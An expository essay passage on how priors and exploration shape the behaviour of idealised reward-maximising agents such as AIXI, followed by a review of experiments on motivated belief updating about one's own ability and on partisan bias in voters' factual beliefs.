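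For example, suppose one environment has a 3-bit program and another has a 5-bit program, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A policy that earns 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.2 in the other gets

0.9/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.119

from the two together. If it earned 0.2 in the simpler one and 0.9 in the other, it would get only about 0.053.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, which is a complicated environment. Legg and Hutter expect a higher score from a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and acts at random 10% of the time. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, as long as its prior uses the same weights as the measure.

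The weights depend on the "reference machine" that runs the programs, which is roughly the programming language. In a language with a one-letter command for "play chess", chess would be a very simple environment. Legg and Hutter argued that the choice of language hardly matters, because any such language can run programs from any other using a translator. Changing the language therefore adds at most the translator's length to K, and for reasonable languages the translator is short.

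This is a good argument when the agent only predicts. Such an agent sees what comes next regardless of what it predicted, so an odd choice of language causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. But an agent that acts may never see what its other actions would have led to. Leike and Hutter used this difference to construct what they call a dogmatic prior.

### How the dogmatic prior works

The construction can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however bad. For example, in a game of guessing how many of two coins will land heads, with a reward of 1 for each win, the policy could be to always guess "one head", even though the coins are biased so that "one head" wins 32% of rounds and "two heads" would win 64%.

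In a penalty environment, as long as the agent guesses "one head", the coin tosses and rewards have the probabilities AIXI would expect under an ordinary prior. If the agent ever guesses anything else, it gets no reward in that round or any later one.

The new prior combines the penalty environment with the ordinary prior. Leike and Hutter give the penalty environment a weight of 1/2 and multiply all the ordinary weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.1, the penalty environment has ten times the weight of everything else together, so AIXI's confidence in it is

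0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.909

AIXI now plays a few rounds and guesses "one head" each time. Whatever it sees, the penalty environment gave those results the same probability, p, as the ordinary prior did. Bayes' rule therefore leaves its confidence unchanged:

(p × 0.909) / (p × 0.909 + p × 0.091) = 0.909

This remains true after a million rounds. AIXI learns from the tosses that the coins are biased, and it correctly comes to expect 0.32 a round from its usual guess. But obeying never gives it any evidence against the penalty.

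Guessing something else looks much worse. AIXI is 90.9% sure that this would end all reward, and even if it led to the maximum reward forever otherwise, it would be worth at most

0.909 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 = 0.091

AIXI will therefore keep guessing "one head" as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.1 from doing so. If it expected less early on, a smaller ε would keep it obedient. With ε = 0.01, it would be 99% sure of the penalty for disobeying, and would obey as long as it expected a reward above 0.01.

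An ordinary prior also includes this penalty environment, but might give it a weight of one in a million. AIXI would then guess "two heads" once it had seen enough tosses, and its first win would rule out the penalty environment. The dogmatic AIXI would also change its mind after one win, unlike the heating engineer who started out 100% sure of a faulty valve, but it never collects that evidence.

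### Perfect updating and terrible scores

Leike and Hutter give a similar example in which AIXI has to predict a string of zeros and ones and earns 1 for each correct prediction. The policy they choose gets every third prediction right, so it earns an average of one third per prediction. With a dogmatic prior for this policy, AIXI follows it and does worse than someone guessing at random, who would get half right.

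Neither example depends on a fault in how AIXI updates its beliefs. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the reward its own policy will earn converges to the true value as it follows that policy. AIXI might even predict the next digit correctly and still give the wrong answer, because it believes the right answer would end all its rewards.

This convergence result depends on AIXI modelling itself as outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant that predicts its own actions in the same way as everything else. In a simple environment where the reward equals the agent's action, either 0 or 1, the variant never reliably learns this rule for some sequences of actions. Whether it would ever choose such a sequence is unknown. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, avoid the problem by using a wider set of hypotheses, which includes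 worlds that contain the agent itself. If the true world is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth.

Leike and Hutter's corollary "Some AIXIs are Stupid" generalises the examples. For any weights used to measure intelligence, there is another prior that gives AIXI a score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. The proof starts with a policy that earns close to the minimum reward. A lookup table can store such a policy, as the section on lookup tables explained, and a dogmatic prior then makes AIXI imitate it.

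The same trick works on the measure of intelligence. Suppose an ordinary AIXI's first action is to press the left button. Someone could give 90% of the weight to an environment where pressing left first means no reward ever, and pressing any other button first means the maximum reward forever. AIXI would then score at most 0.1, while an agent that pressed another button first would score at least 0.9. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of weights.

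An agent with a fixed lifetime can even have a prior that makes all policies equally good. Suppose it lives for 100 steps, has two buttons, and believes that a hidden coin toss at each step decides whether to swap the buttons' effects. Each button is then equally likely to have either effect. Every action has the same expected reward, so AIXI could do anything and still maximise expected reward.

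Dominitz and Manski's minimum standard, which rules out only dominated choices, doesn't seem to depend on the weights. But Leike and Hutter proved that no policy is dominated if every computable environment is possible. If a rival does better than a policy in one environment, there is always another environment that gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that follows the original policy at the point where the two differ, and nothing to an agent that follows the rival. So by this standard, even the AIXI that loses to a random guesser has done nothing unintelligent. To criticise it, one has to say that some environments are more plausible than others.

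Some recent papers still overstate AIXI's optimality. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) states that AIXI eventually behaves optimally if its prior gives the true environment any weight. The dogmatic prior meets this condition because it gives weight to every environment that the ordinary prior does, yet AIXI never improves under it. *From AGI to ASI* makes the safer claim that AIXI maximises reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by its prior. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that objective guarantees are hard to prove for agents meant to succeed across so many environments.

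### Whether the example is too artificial

Leike and Hutter accept the objection that their priors are unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of "natural" that excludes them. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank reference machines by how easily they can simulate one another, but found that the calculation has no stable answer.

Another idea is to accept only machines that need a short translator to and from some standard machine, but a dogmatic machine can still qualify. With ε = 0.1, it needs only four extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to include the policy, but a policy such as "always guess one head" takes few bits. Someone would also still have to choose the standard machine, which supports Dominitz and Manski's complaint about simplicity.

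The artificial prior is still a fair counterexample to the claim that maximising expected reward guarantees intelligent behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about how often real agents will behave this way, since someone had to design the prior to cause this behaviour. An agent with a reasonable prior might explore quite well.

Some agents are immune. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward. Suppose it is 95% sure that the dogmatic policy's next answer is wrong. Obeying is then worth only 0.05 to it. Giving the other answer is worth about

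0.091 × 0.95 ≈ 0.086

so it takes the risk, and if it is right, its reward disproves the penalty environment. A patient agent would have obeyed, because it would also count the third of all future predictions that it expects to get right. This is the reverse of the slot-machine problem, where patience gave the player a reason to explore.

Caring only about the next reward is a drastic solution, though. Legg and Hutter point out that looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess, and that for any limit there is some task that requires looking further.

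AIXI's problem also disappears in environments where no mistake is permanent. In an ergodic Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. This excludes environments that withhold all reward forever after one wrong move. If the agent considers only ergodic environments and looks further and further ahead as it ages, maximising expected reward eventually leads to optimal behaviour. But people and robots can make permanent mistakes, so this result may not help them much.

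### The price of exploring enough

A more general solution is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random, with probabilities that match its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. In the coin game, the dogmatic agent would pick something other than the penalty environment about one time in eleven. If it had already learned that the coins were biased, it would then probably guess "two heads", and it would soon find out that there was no penalty.

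Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an agent using Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal. Roughly, this means that in the long run it does as well as the best policy could from the same position. If the environment also lets the agent recover from mistakes, its average loss per step compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes another agent, AIQI, that occasionally acts at random. It predicts how much reward each action will lead to, without modelling the rest of its environment. Suppose each reward counts 1% less than the one before, and the designer wants AIQI to end up within 0.1 of the best possible value. The paper's proof then requires AIQI to act at random at a rate above zero but no higher than one step in 10,000. The proof also assumes that the true pattern of rewards is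 among AIQI's hypotheses. AIXI can't have a comparable guarantee. An earlier theorem the paper cites implies that no agent without randomness can be guaranteed to end up within less than 0.25 of the best value in every computable environment.

AIXI is better than AIQI in one respect, which is learning from actions it didn't choose. Suppose someone else chooses the actions for a long time and AIXI only observes the results. If some policy could learn to act optimally from those observations, AIXI would too, while AIQI sometimes wouldn't. This suggests that AIXI is better at using evidence than at gathering it. But the guarantee holds only for limited sets of environments. If every computable environment is possible, no policy can learn to act optimally this way.

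More exploration also brings more danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, eventually be either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They count the latter as a serious loss of ability, because a real-world agent would have to be very restricted to be unable to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the agent can't get near-maximum reward forever.

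The reason is that such an agent has to try everything, over and over again. Suppose it has jumped off a roof ten times and decides never to do so again. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh jump. If that were the real environment, the agent would miss out forever, so it wouldn't be optimal there. An agent that has to be optimal everywhere must therefore jump again, and the same argument applies after the eleventh jump and every later one. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is

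0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

This can happen even when the agent knows the risk. Leike and Hutter say that BayesExp, an agent that explores whenever it expects to learn enough, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. These actions don't make it any less asymptotically optimal. An agent in a trap it can't escape still counts as optimal by this standard, because no policy could do better from there.

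As a child, one author of the "Curiosity" paper wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's decision to stop exploring can be equally reasonable.

They give an example with two buttons. One always pays 0.5. The other pays nothing at first, but it may start paying 1 at some unknown step and continue forever. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this will ever happen, and a 25% chance that the button already works. Each reward counts 10% less than the one before. Trying the uncertain button at the start and then returning to the safe one if it pays nothing is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries the button at step 100 and it still pays nothing, the chance that it will ever work falls to 1 in 103. Another try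 is then worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5, so the agent should give up on the button.

The child, the agent with two buttons and the dogmatic AIXI all refuse to test something because they expect the test to do more harm than good. The child has good reason to expect this because he has seen people and objects fall, but the dogmatic AIXI has no evidence for the penalty it expects. Its behaviour is stupid because its prior is unreasonable, and neither Bayes' rule nor the aim of maximising reward can correct that prior without the evidence that AIXI refuses to collect.

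Cohen and colleagues propose getting that evidence from a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes lets the mentor choose its actions, more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. In a simple simulated environment with permanent dangers and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

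A mentor could also correct a dogmatic agent, since one winning guess of "two heads" would disprove the penalty environment. But this works only if the mentor is willing to take the action the agent avoids and can tell which risks are safe to take.

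## People who discount bad news about themselves

The dogmatic AIXI avoids testing its belief because it expects the test to reduce its reward. People sometimes seem to avoid or play down evidence against a belief because they enjoy the belief itself. Someone may like thinking she is clever whether or not it helps her get anything else.

Overconfidence alone doesn't prove that people discount bad news about themselves. In a 1981 survey, 88% of American drivers considered themselves safer than the median driver. Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, point out that most drivers could reasonably think so. Suppose 50 of 100 drivers are safe and never have accidents, and 20 of the 50 unsafe ones have had one. Of the 80 drivers with a clean record, 50 are safe, so by Bayes' rule each of the 80 should put her chance of being safe at 62.5%. To find out whether people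 discount bad news, researchers have to measure how beliefs change as evidence arrives.

### When a belief is its own reward

In standard economic theory, a belief is useful only because it guides decisions. Some economists add belief utility, the satisfaction or social benefit of holding a belief, apart from whether it is true:

total utility = value of outcomes + value of holding the belief

In a 2005 model by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, part of people's well-being comes from looking forward to good things that may not happen. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argued in 2002 that confidence can also make up for weak self-control by helping people persist at difficult tasks. They thought reality limits how far people can distort their beliefs.

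A small example shows why some distortion might benefit a person. Suppose the heating engineer's evidence supports a 50% chance that she has the skill for a difficult kind of repair. A customer offers her $100 if she succeeds. The job will cost her between nothing and $100 in time and parts, with every amount equally likely, and she learns the cost before deciding whether to accept. If she is 60% confident, she accepts whenever the cost is below $60. She also enjoys thinking of herself as skilled, and being certain of it would be worth $10 to her.

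| Her confidence | Average earnings | Value of the belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $12.50 | $5 | $17.50 |
| 60% | $12.00 | $6 | $18.00 |
| 70% | $10.50 | $7 | $17.50 |
| 80% | $8.00 | $8 | $16.00 |

At 60%, she takes some jobs she should refuse and earns 50 cents less on average, but she gains a dollar's worth of satisfaction. Further exaggeration soon stops paying, because the satisfaction grows in proportion to the distortion while the losses grow with its square. Drobner and Goerg (2022), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, use a model with the same structure, and it gives a general answer:

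best belief − correct belief = α / (M + 2γ)

Here α is the value of being certain of the good news, M is the value of accuracy, and γ is the mental effort of distorting reality. The engineer's α is $10, her M is $100 and her γ is zero, so her best belief is 10 percentage points too high.

The engineer can't knowingly choose this belief, because if she knew she had added ten points, she would subtract them. Mobius and colleagues therefore assume that people decide in advance how much weight to give good and bad news about themselves, then apply Bayes' rule with those weights.

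Their model predicts that people will give good news more weight than bad, and respond too weakly to both. Suppose someone is in the bottom half of a group, and each signal she gets about this is right 75% of the time. She will receive about three bad signals for every good one, so she can keep her confidence steady only by giving a good signal three times the weight of a bad one. But if she gave both a lot of weight, her confidence would still swing widely, and she would sometimes take on far too much. Over a long series of signals, she does best if she also responds very little to each one.

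*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) describes simulations of a related model that reproduce several known features of how people update their beliefs. The simulations show that belief utility could produce these patterns, but it would take experiments to find out whether it does so in people.

### News about one's own intelligence

David Eil and Justin Rao ran one of the first such experiments, published in 2011. They ranked students in groups of ten, either by score on an intelligence test or by how attractive other participants found them. Each student estimated her own rank, then three times learned whether she ranked above or below a randomly chosen member of her group and estimated again. Each comparison was truthful but gave her only partial information about her rank. For example, a student who ranks third beats seven of the nine others, so she has a 78% chance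 of hearing good news.

The students followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news their estimates were less predictable and depended less on the strength of the evidence. Eil and Rao found no such difference in a neutral control task. Students with low confidence were also averse to learning more.

To encourage honest answers, Eil and Rao paid participants less the further their estimates were from the truth. Mobius and colleagues point out that this rewards honesty only from people who don't mind risk, because a cautious person can reduce her risk by giving a less extreme estimate.

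Their own experiment avoided this problem. Students took a four-minute online intelligence test and then estimated how likely they were to have scored in the top half. Four times, they received a signal of "top" or "bottom" and gave a new estimate. Each signal was equally likely to come from either of two imaginary robots. Wise Bob always told the truth and Joke Bob answered at random, so a signal was right 75% of the time.

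Each student named the probability x at which she would be equally happy to win $3 with probability x or to win $3 if she was in the top half. The computer then drew a probability at random. If it was higher than x, she won $3 with that probability. Otherwise, she won $3 only if she was in the top half. Under this rule, exaggerating her confidence could only hurt her. Suppose she is 60% confident but claims to be 80% confident, and the computer draws 70%. She then wins only if she is in the top half, which she thinks is 60% likely, when an honest answer would have given her a 70% chance.

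By Bayes' rule, a student who starts at 50% should move to 75% after one good signal or 25% after one bad signal. Based on the responses that Mobius and colleagues measured, she would move to about 60% after a good signal and 42% after a bad one. The students therefore changed their beliefs too little after both kinds of signal, especially bad ones. The 224 students who received two good and two bad signals should have ended as confident as they began, but their confidence rose by 4.8 points on average.

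This analysis covers 656 students. It excludes another 402 who completed the experiment but either never changed their stated belief or moved it in the wrong direction at least once. Including them didn't change the main conclusions. Students who scored in the top half of the test were as biased as the rest, which suggests that the bias did not come only from a lack of ability.

A month later, some students repeated the task with signals about a robot's performance instead of their own. In the main comparison, they responded about twice as strongly to the robot signals, as one would expect if self-image had been holding them back. But that comparison used only 160 belief changes, from about 20 people. The difference almost disappeared when Mobius and colleagues included everyone who had received the same signals both times, even those who had moved in the wrong direction, so the robot task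 is weaker evidence about self-image than the main comparison suggests.

Finally, the students said how much they would pay for $2 alone, and for $2 plus an email revealing which half they were in. The difference between the two bids, which is the value they placed on the information, averaged 16.5 cents but was negative for 9% of students. Good's theorem rules out a negative value for someone who uses information only to make better decisions. Some negative values may have been careless bids, but they were more common among less confident students, as the model predicts. This also held when students were less confident by chance, because they had been given a harder version of the test or unlucky signals, though that evidence is less precise.

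### Experiments that disagree

In *Good news and bad news are still news*, Coutts (2018) compared news that people cared about with news they had no reason to care about. He asked 326 participants in New York how likely four events were. Two were about dice, one was whether they had guessed a past day's temperature correctly, and one was whether they had scored in the top 15% on a maths and English test. For each event, half the participants stood to win an extra $80 if it had happened. Participants then received three signals, each with a two-thirds chance of being right.

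The participants gave more weight to signals that an event had not happened, which is the opposite of optimism. They did this about as much whether or not they had anything at stake, even with dice. Coutts found that the tendency was stronger after runs of negative signals, which were common because the events were rare.

He also had some participants judge a stranger's test score instead of their own. People updated more unevenly about themselves than about strangers, but they updated just as unevenly about dice as about themselves. Without the dice task, he might have concluded that self-image was distorting people's beliefs. This is a good reason to be careful with any experiment that has a single control task, like the robot.

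Coutts's result is better evidence about money than about self-image, since only about 30% of the events he counted as good or bad news concerned a participant's own ability. Kai Barron's experiment, reported in *Belief updating*, was entirely about money. Participants whose earnings depended on which urn a ball had come from did not favour good news. On average they came close to Bayes' rule. Individuals varied a lot, but Barron found no sizeable group who consistently favoured good news.

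Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, suspects that a small sum of money gives people too little pleasure for the effect to show. In her experiment, participants took an intelligence test and estimated their rank from 1 (the top tenth) to 10. They then saw a numbered ball from one of two boxes. The first box held balls numbered 1 to 10, and every ball in the second carried the participant's true rank. Participants estimated the chance that the ball came from the second box.

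Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that she is in rank 2, and the ball says 2. The random box had a 10% chance of producing that number, so she should put the probability that it shows her true rank at

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 67%

Participants gave probabilities about 10 points higher when the ball showed 1, 2 or 3 than when it showed a worse rank. A control group considered every possible number without receiving one, and showed no such difference. This control is better than the robot because both groups were judging the same evidence about themselves. Using it still requires assuming that thinking about hypothetical news differs from receiving real news only in how it feels.

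Drobner and Goerg gave 419 participants real feedback on an intelligence test and varied how much the result mattered to them. Participants took the test, estimated their chance of being in the top half, and then read one of two articles. One presented evidence that such tests predict income and health, and the other argued that they are not a valid measure of intelligence. Everyone then received two signals about whether they were in the top half, each with a two-thirds chance of being right.

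People who had read that the tests matter ended up 4.8 points more confident than the others, after allowing for their initial confidence, sex and test scores. The table compares how strongly people responded to news in three of these experiments. A response of 1 matches Bayes' rule. In the neutral row, "good" means only that the signal indicated the event had happened.

| Experiment | Response to good news | Response to bad news |
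|---|---|---|
| Mobius and colleagues, own test rank | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Drobner and Goerg, told that the test matters | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Drobner and Goerg, told that it doesn't | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Coutts, something at stake | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Coutts, neutral events | 0.58 | 0.81 |

Drobner and Goerg registered their plan in advance and assigned the articles at random, so this is some of the best evidence that people favour good news because they care about the answer. But part of the effect came from people who became more confident after bad news. Without them and those who left a belief unchanged, the two groups no longer differed reliably.

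How people receive bad news may also affect whether they discount it. In *Protecting the ego* (2022), Castagnetti and Schmacker let people choose how they would receive feedback. Bad news could be a red sign saying "You are in the bottom half" or a grey sign with only three dots, which meant the same thing to anyone who knew how the signs worked. People were 26 percentage points more likely to choose feedback that used the less noticeable grey sign when the feedback concerned their intelligence than when it concerned a random number. They then gave bad news less weight than good news if it came as the grey sign, but gave the two equal weight if the bad news was explicit.

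Castagnetti and Schmacker list three earlier papers in which people favoured good news, five that found no difference and three in which people favoured bad news. This count doesn't reflect the size or quality of the experiments, but it is enough to reject the idea that people always discount bad news. People seem to favour good news when it concerns a trait they value, and when the feedback leaves some room for interpretation. In an earlier experiment by Drobner, they stopped doing so if they expected to learn the truth immediately, perhaps because the pleasure would be brief. This narrower claim is still tentative, because the evidence for each condition comes from only one or two experiments.

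The evidence that people respond too weakly to all news is more consistent, since every response in the table is below 1. But Coutts found the same weak response with dice, so much of it probably has nothing to do with self-image.

### The dispute over disease and burglary

The best-known evidence outside economics comes from a 2011 study by the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues. They asked people how likely they were to suffer misfortunes such as Alzheimer's disease or a robbery, showed them how common each misfortune was, and then asked them to estimate their own risk again. The participants, who were not paid for accuracy, changed their estimates more when the news was better than expected.

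In 2016 Punit Shah and colleagues argued that flaws in the method could create this pattern without any optimism. The scoring is one possible flaw. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* explains that the task counts news as bad if a person's first estimate of her own risk is lower than the average risk she is then shown.

Suppose a non-smoker thinks the average person has a 30% chance of getting a certain lung disease, and that her own chance is a third of that, or 10%. She then learns that the average is only 20%. This is good news, and she sensibly lowers her own estimate to about 7%. But the task counts the 20% figure as bad news because it is higher than her first estimate of 10%, so she appears to have moved her estimate the wrong way and ignored a warning.

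Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that the critics' own methods were flawed. They reported that the bias survived three tests and also appeared with pleasant events, where good news means the event is more likely than expected.

*Optimism where there is none*, a later paper from the critics' side, reports three preregistered studies with 300 people in total. In these studies, the usual methods showed an apparent bias even for neutral events, about which nobody could be optimistic. But *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports that another team failed to replicate this.

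A comparison with Bayes' rule is more informative than the raw difference between good and bad news. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, 27 people changed their estimates by 1.1 points more after good news than after bad. Simulated people who followed Bayes' rule changed theirs by 0.9 points more after bad news. If the scoring alone had caused the bias, it should have appeared in the simulation as well. This favours Sharot's side, but the sample and the total difference of 2 points are both small, and the simulation's result depends on its assumptions about what each person knew.

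### Four ways of not updating

Most of these experiments measure whether people give bad news too little weight when they receive it. A person can also protect her good opinion of herself by refusing to look, by forgetting the news later, or by deciding that the trait doesn't matter. These responses have different implications for whether she is maximising reward.

Some people will pay to avoid information about themselves, which is the clearest sign that a belief has value of its own. They may still update correctly on everything they do see. Suppose the engineer lacks the skill for the difficult repair. If she is 10% confident that she has it, she loses 50 cents on average by taking jobs she can't do, but gets $1 worth of satisfaction from her belief, so learning the truth would leave her 50 cents worse off. If she is 30% confident, she loses $4.50 and gets only $3 worth of satisfaction,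 so she would be better off knowing. This is why the model of Mobius and colleagues predicts that less confident people will avoid information.

It is harder to tell why someone gives bad news too little weight. The engineer who settles on 60% is maximising total reward, but a person who misjudges a signal's reliability could reach the same belief. In the experiment by Mobius and colleagues, the students' updating cost them 36% of what they could have earned by using the signals well. If they were maximising reward, the satisfaction of thinking well of themselves must have been worth at least that much to them. Assuming that it was would be circular, so researchers need to predict when the bias will grow or shrink.

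Someone can update properly on bad news and still end up overconfident by forgetting it later. Castagnetti and Schmacker cite experiments by Florian Zimmermann (2020) and by Soo Hong Chew and colleagues in which people were more likely to forget bad results on an intelligence test than good ones. According to Kozakiewicz, Zimmermann found that people didn't favour good news when they first updated, but the effect of the bad news later faded. This could suit a reward maximiser if her important decisions come soon after the news, because she can make them with accurate beliefs and feel better about herself later. If her decisions come years afterwards, she loses reward by forgetting. Poor memory alone should erase good and bad results equally, unless one kind was more memorable.

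Someone who decides that a trait doesn't matter can keep an accurate belief about her rank. Drobner and Goerg found that people who happened to receive more bad signals rated the intelligence test as less important for success and said they had put less effort into it. This happened mainly among the minority who had not updated optimistically, so playing down the test seems to be an alternative to updating optimistically. In Drobner and Goerg's formula, these people reduce α, the value of the belief, rather than raising the belief itself. They change what they find rewarding, whereas the agents in the earlier sections had to take their reward as given.

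But doubting a test after a bad result can also be good reasoning. Suppose a student is 80% sure that she is intelligent and 50% sure that a test is valid. A valid test puts 90% of intelligent people in the top half and 10% of the others, while an invalid test is no better than a coin toss. She should expect to land in the bottom half with probability

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

if the test is valid, and 0.5 if it isn't. When she does land there, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence in the test to

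(0.26 × 0.5) / (0.26 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.34

Suppose someone does badly on a test and says that the test is unreliable or that she didn't try hard. One could check whether she is protecting herself by showing her a stranger with the same abilities and the same result. If she trusts the test more when the stranger does badly, her doubts about it are probably self-serving. Her claim about effort is more suspicious, since people know how hard they tried before they see the result.

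If the errors in these experiments were only noise, they would be flattering and unflattering equally often, and they wouldn't depend on whether people had just read that the test matters. The 4.8-point rise after balanced signals and Drobner and Goerg's two articles are both evidence against pure noise. A consistent mistake in reasoning is harder to rule out, because it can also produce errors in one direction, as it did with Coutts's dice.

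The formula also predicts a smaller bias when people are paid more for accuracy. If being certain of the good news is worth 20 cents to someone and distorting reality takes no effort, her belief should be 10 points too high when M is $2, but only 1 point too high when M is $20. Coutts paid people $3, $10 or $20 for accuracy and saw no clear effect on how they updated. But he had found no flattering bias that a higher payment could reduce. A better test would vary the payment among people who had just read that the intelligence test predicts their future income.

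## Voters and partisans: false beliefs that cost the believer nothing

An engineer who overrates her skill loses money whenever she takes a job she can't do. If she is wrong about tariffs, she loses almost nothing, because her opinion has hardly any effect on trade policy. Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* that people therefore allow themselves far more error in politics than at work.

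Caplan, an American economist, calls this rational irrationality. Like the models of belief utility in the previous section, his theory assumes that people enjoy some beliefs more than others. He treats irrationality as something people buy, like oranges, at a price equal to whatever they give up by holding the false belief. When the price falls, they buy more. They needn't work this out consciously. By default they believe what feels best, and they think harder when it looks like they could lose a lot by being wrong.

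The older theory of rational ignorance is only that voters don't study politics because it isn't worth their time. But someone who is merely ignorant about whether the death penalty deters murder should say she doesn't know. Caplan points out that most people with definite views on the question have never felt the need to look at the research.

His students, for example, often get angry when he tells them that excessive wages cause unemployment, yet none of them asks for a million dollars on a job application. Stalin let the quack biologist Trofim Lysenko drive thousands of geneticists and plant biologists from their jobs, which damaged Soviet farming. A similar campaign against modern physics ended abruptly after the head of the atomic project warned that rejecting relativity and quantum mechanics would mean giving up the bomb, which Stalin badly wanted.

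Caplan admits that examples can't prove his theory. Stalin may never have believed the official doctrine, and the students may have understood wages all along.

### What a wrong vote costs

Suppose one of two policies would leave a voter $10,000 better off, and she supports the other one by mistake. Her vote affects the result only if it is decisive, so the expected cost of her mistake is

probability of a decisive vote × difference between the policies

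Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated this probability a week before the 2008 American presidential election. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance of a tie there if it was. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, so a $10,000 mistake would cost her

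$10,000 / 60,000,000 ≈ 0.017 cents

In the four states where a vote was most likely to matter, its chance of deciding the election was about 1 in 10 million, and the mistake would cost a tenth of a cent. Caplan writes in History News Network that it is a fallacy to warn a voter that she will get bad policies unless she thinks clearly, because she will get much the same policies either way.

The calculation changes if she cares about other people. Star Tribune's *Statistically speaking, does it make sense for you to vote?* imagines a candidate who would improve life by the equivalent of $100 for each of 300 million people. That is worth $30 billion, so a 1 in 60 million chance of casting the deciding vote is worth $500. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), shows that in an election that isn't a foregone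 conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than 1 in the number of voters. A larger electorate therefore makes a decisive vote less likely but more valuable, and the two effects roughly cancel.

So only a selfish voter loses nothing by being wrong about politics. Suppose an evening of reading would make a voter 10 percentage points more likely to support the better candidate. If she cares about strangers as much as herself, the evening is worth about $50 to her. If she values a stranger's dollar only as much as her own cent, it is worth 50 cents, and she might reasonably watch television instead.

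Another difficulty is that many people seem to think their vote matters, and someone who believes this will think her errors have consequences. Caplan replies that people's behaviour suggests otherwise, since poll taxes used to reduce turnout significantly. But that shows only that people wouldn't pay much to vote, which could have other causes, such as poverty. A simpler answer is that false beliefs can persist even if voters don't know how unlikely their votes are to matter. Nothing happens to a voter who is wrong about tariffs, so she never gets a reason to reconsider, as an engineer who misdiagnoses boilers does when her customers complain.

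### Beliefs as signs of loyalty

A political belief can also harm the believer socially. Caplan notes that someone with strange views about history risks losing other people's respect, but the danger is "deviance, not error", so a person with sensible views runs the same risk if everyone else's are strange.

Dan Kahan studies how people's group loyalties affect their view of science. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Why We Disregard Uncomfortable Facts* (2014), he argues that an ordinary person's beliefs about global warming won't change the risk it poses to her, but that disagreeing with the people she depends on could do her real harm. Kahan calls the result identity-protective cognition, which means accepting or dismissing evidence according to what one's group believes.

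Suppose disagreeing with her neighbours about the climate gives a shopkeeper a 1% chance of losing $5,000 in business. The expected cost is $50, about 300,000 times the average voter's expected cost from her own $10,000 mistake. Even if the shopkeeper cares a little about strangers, agreeing with the neighbours may be the better choice for her.

However, the neighbours can punish only what she says, so she could privately follow the evidence and publicly agree with them. Kahan's theory must therefore explain why she would also believe what she says. Perhaps a lifetime of pretending is tiring, and sincere people are more convincing. A false survey answer may likewise express a mistaken belief or just be a show of support.

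### Paying people to be right

Americans give noticeably partisan answers to factual questions. Pacific Standard's *Democrats and Republicans Are Full of It—and They Know It* describes a question about unemployment. Unemployment had fallen, and 80% of strong Republicans said so. Republicans were much closer to the truth than Democrats.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues paid some participants small sums for correct answers, to test whether people believe the partisan answers they give to factual questions. In two experiments, the payments reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When participants were also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%.

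An example with invented payments shows why the second payment helps. Suppose a question has four possible answers, a correct one earns $1, and a Democrat has no idea which is right. Supporting her party gives her satisfaction worth 5 cents. A guess is worth 25 cents to her, or 30 if it flatters her party, so she gives the party's answer. If "don't know" pays 33 cents, she admits that she doesn't know.

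Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reported similar results in the same year. They asked nationally representative samples about the economy and either paid participants for accurate answers or displayed an appeal to answer accurately. Each method significantly reduced the partisan gap. Participants lost nothing by ignoring the appeal, so its effect suggests that many of them had been treating a factual question as a request for their opinion.

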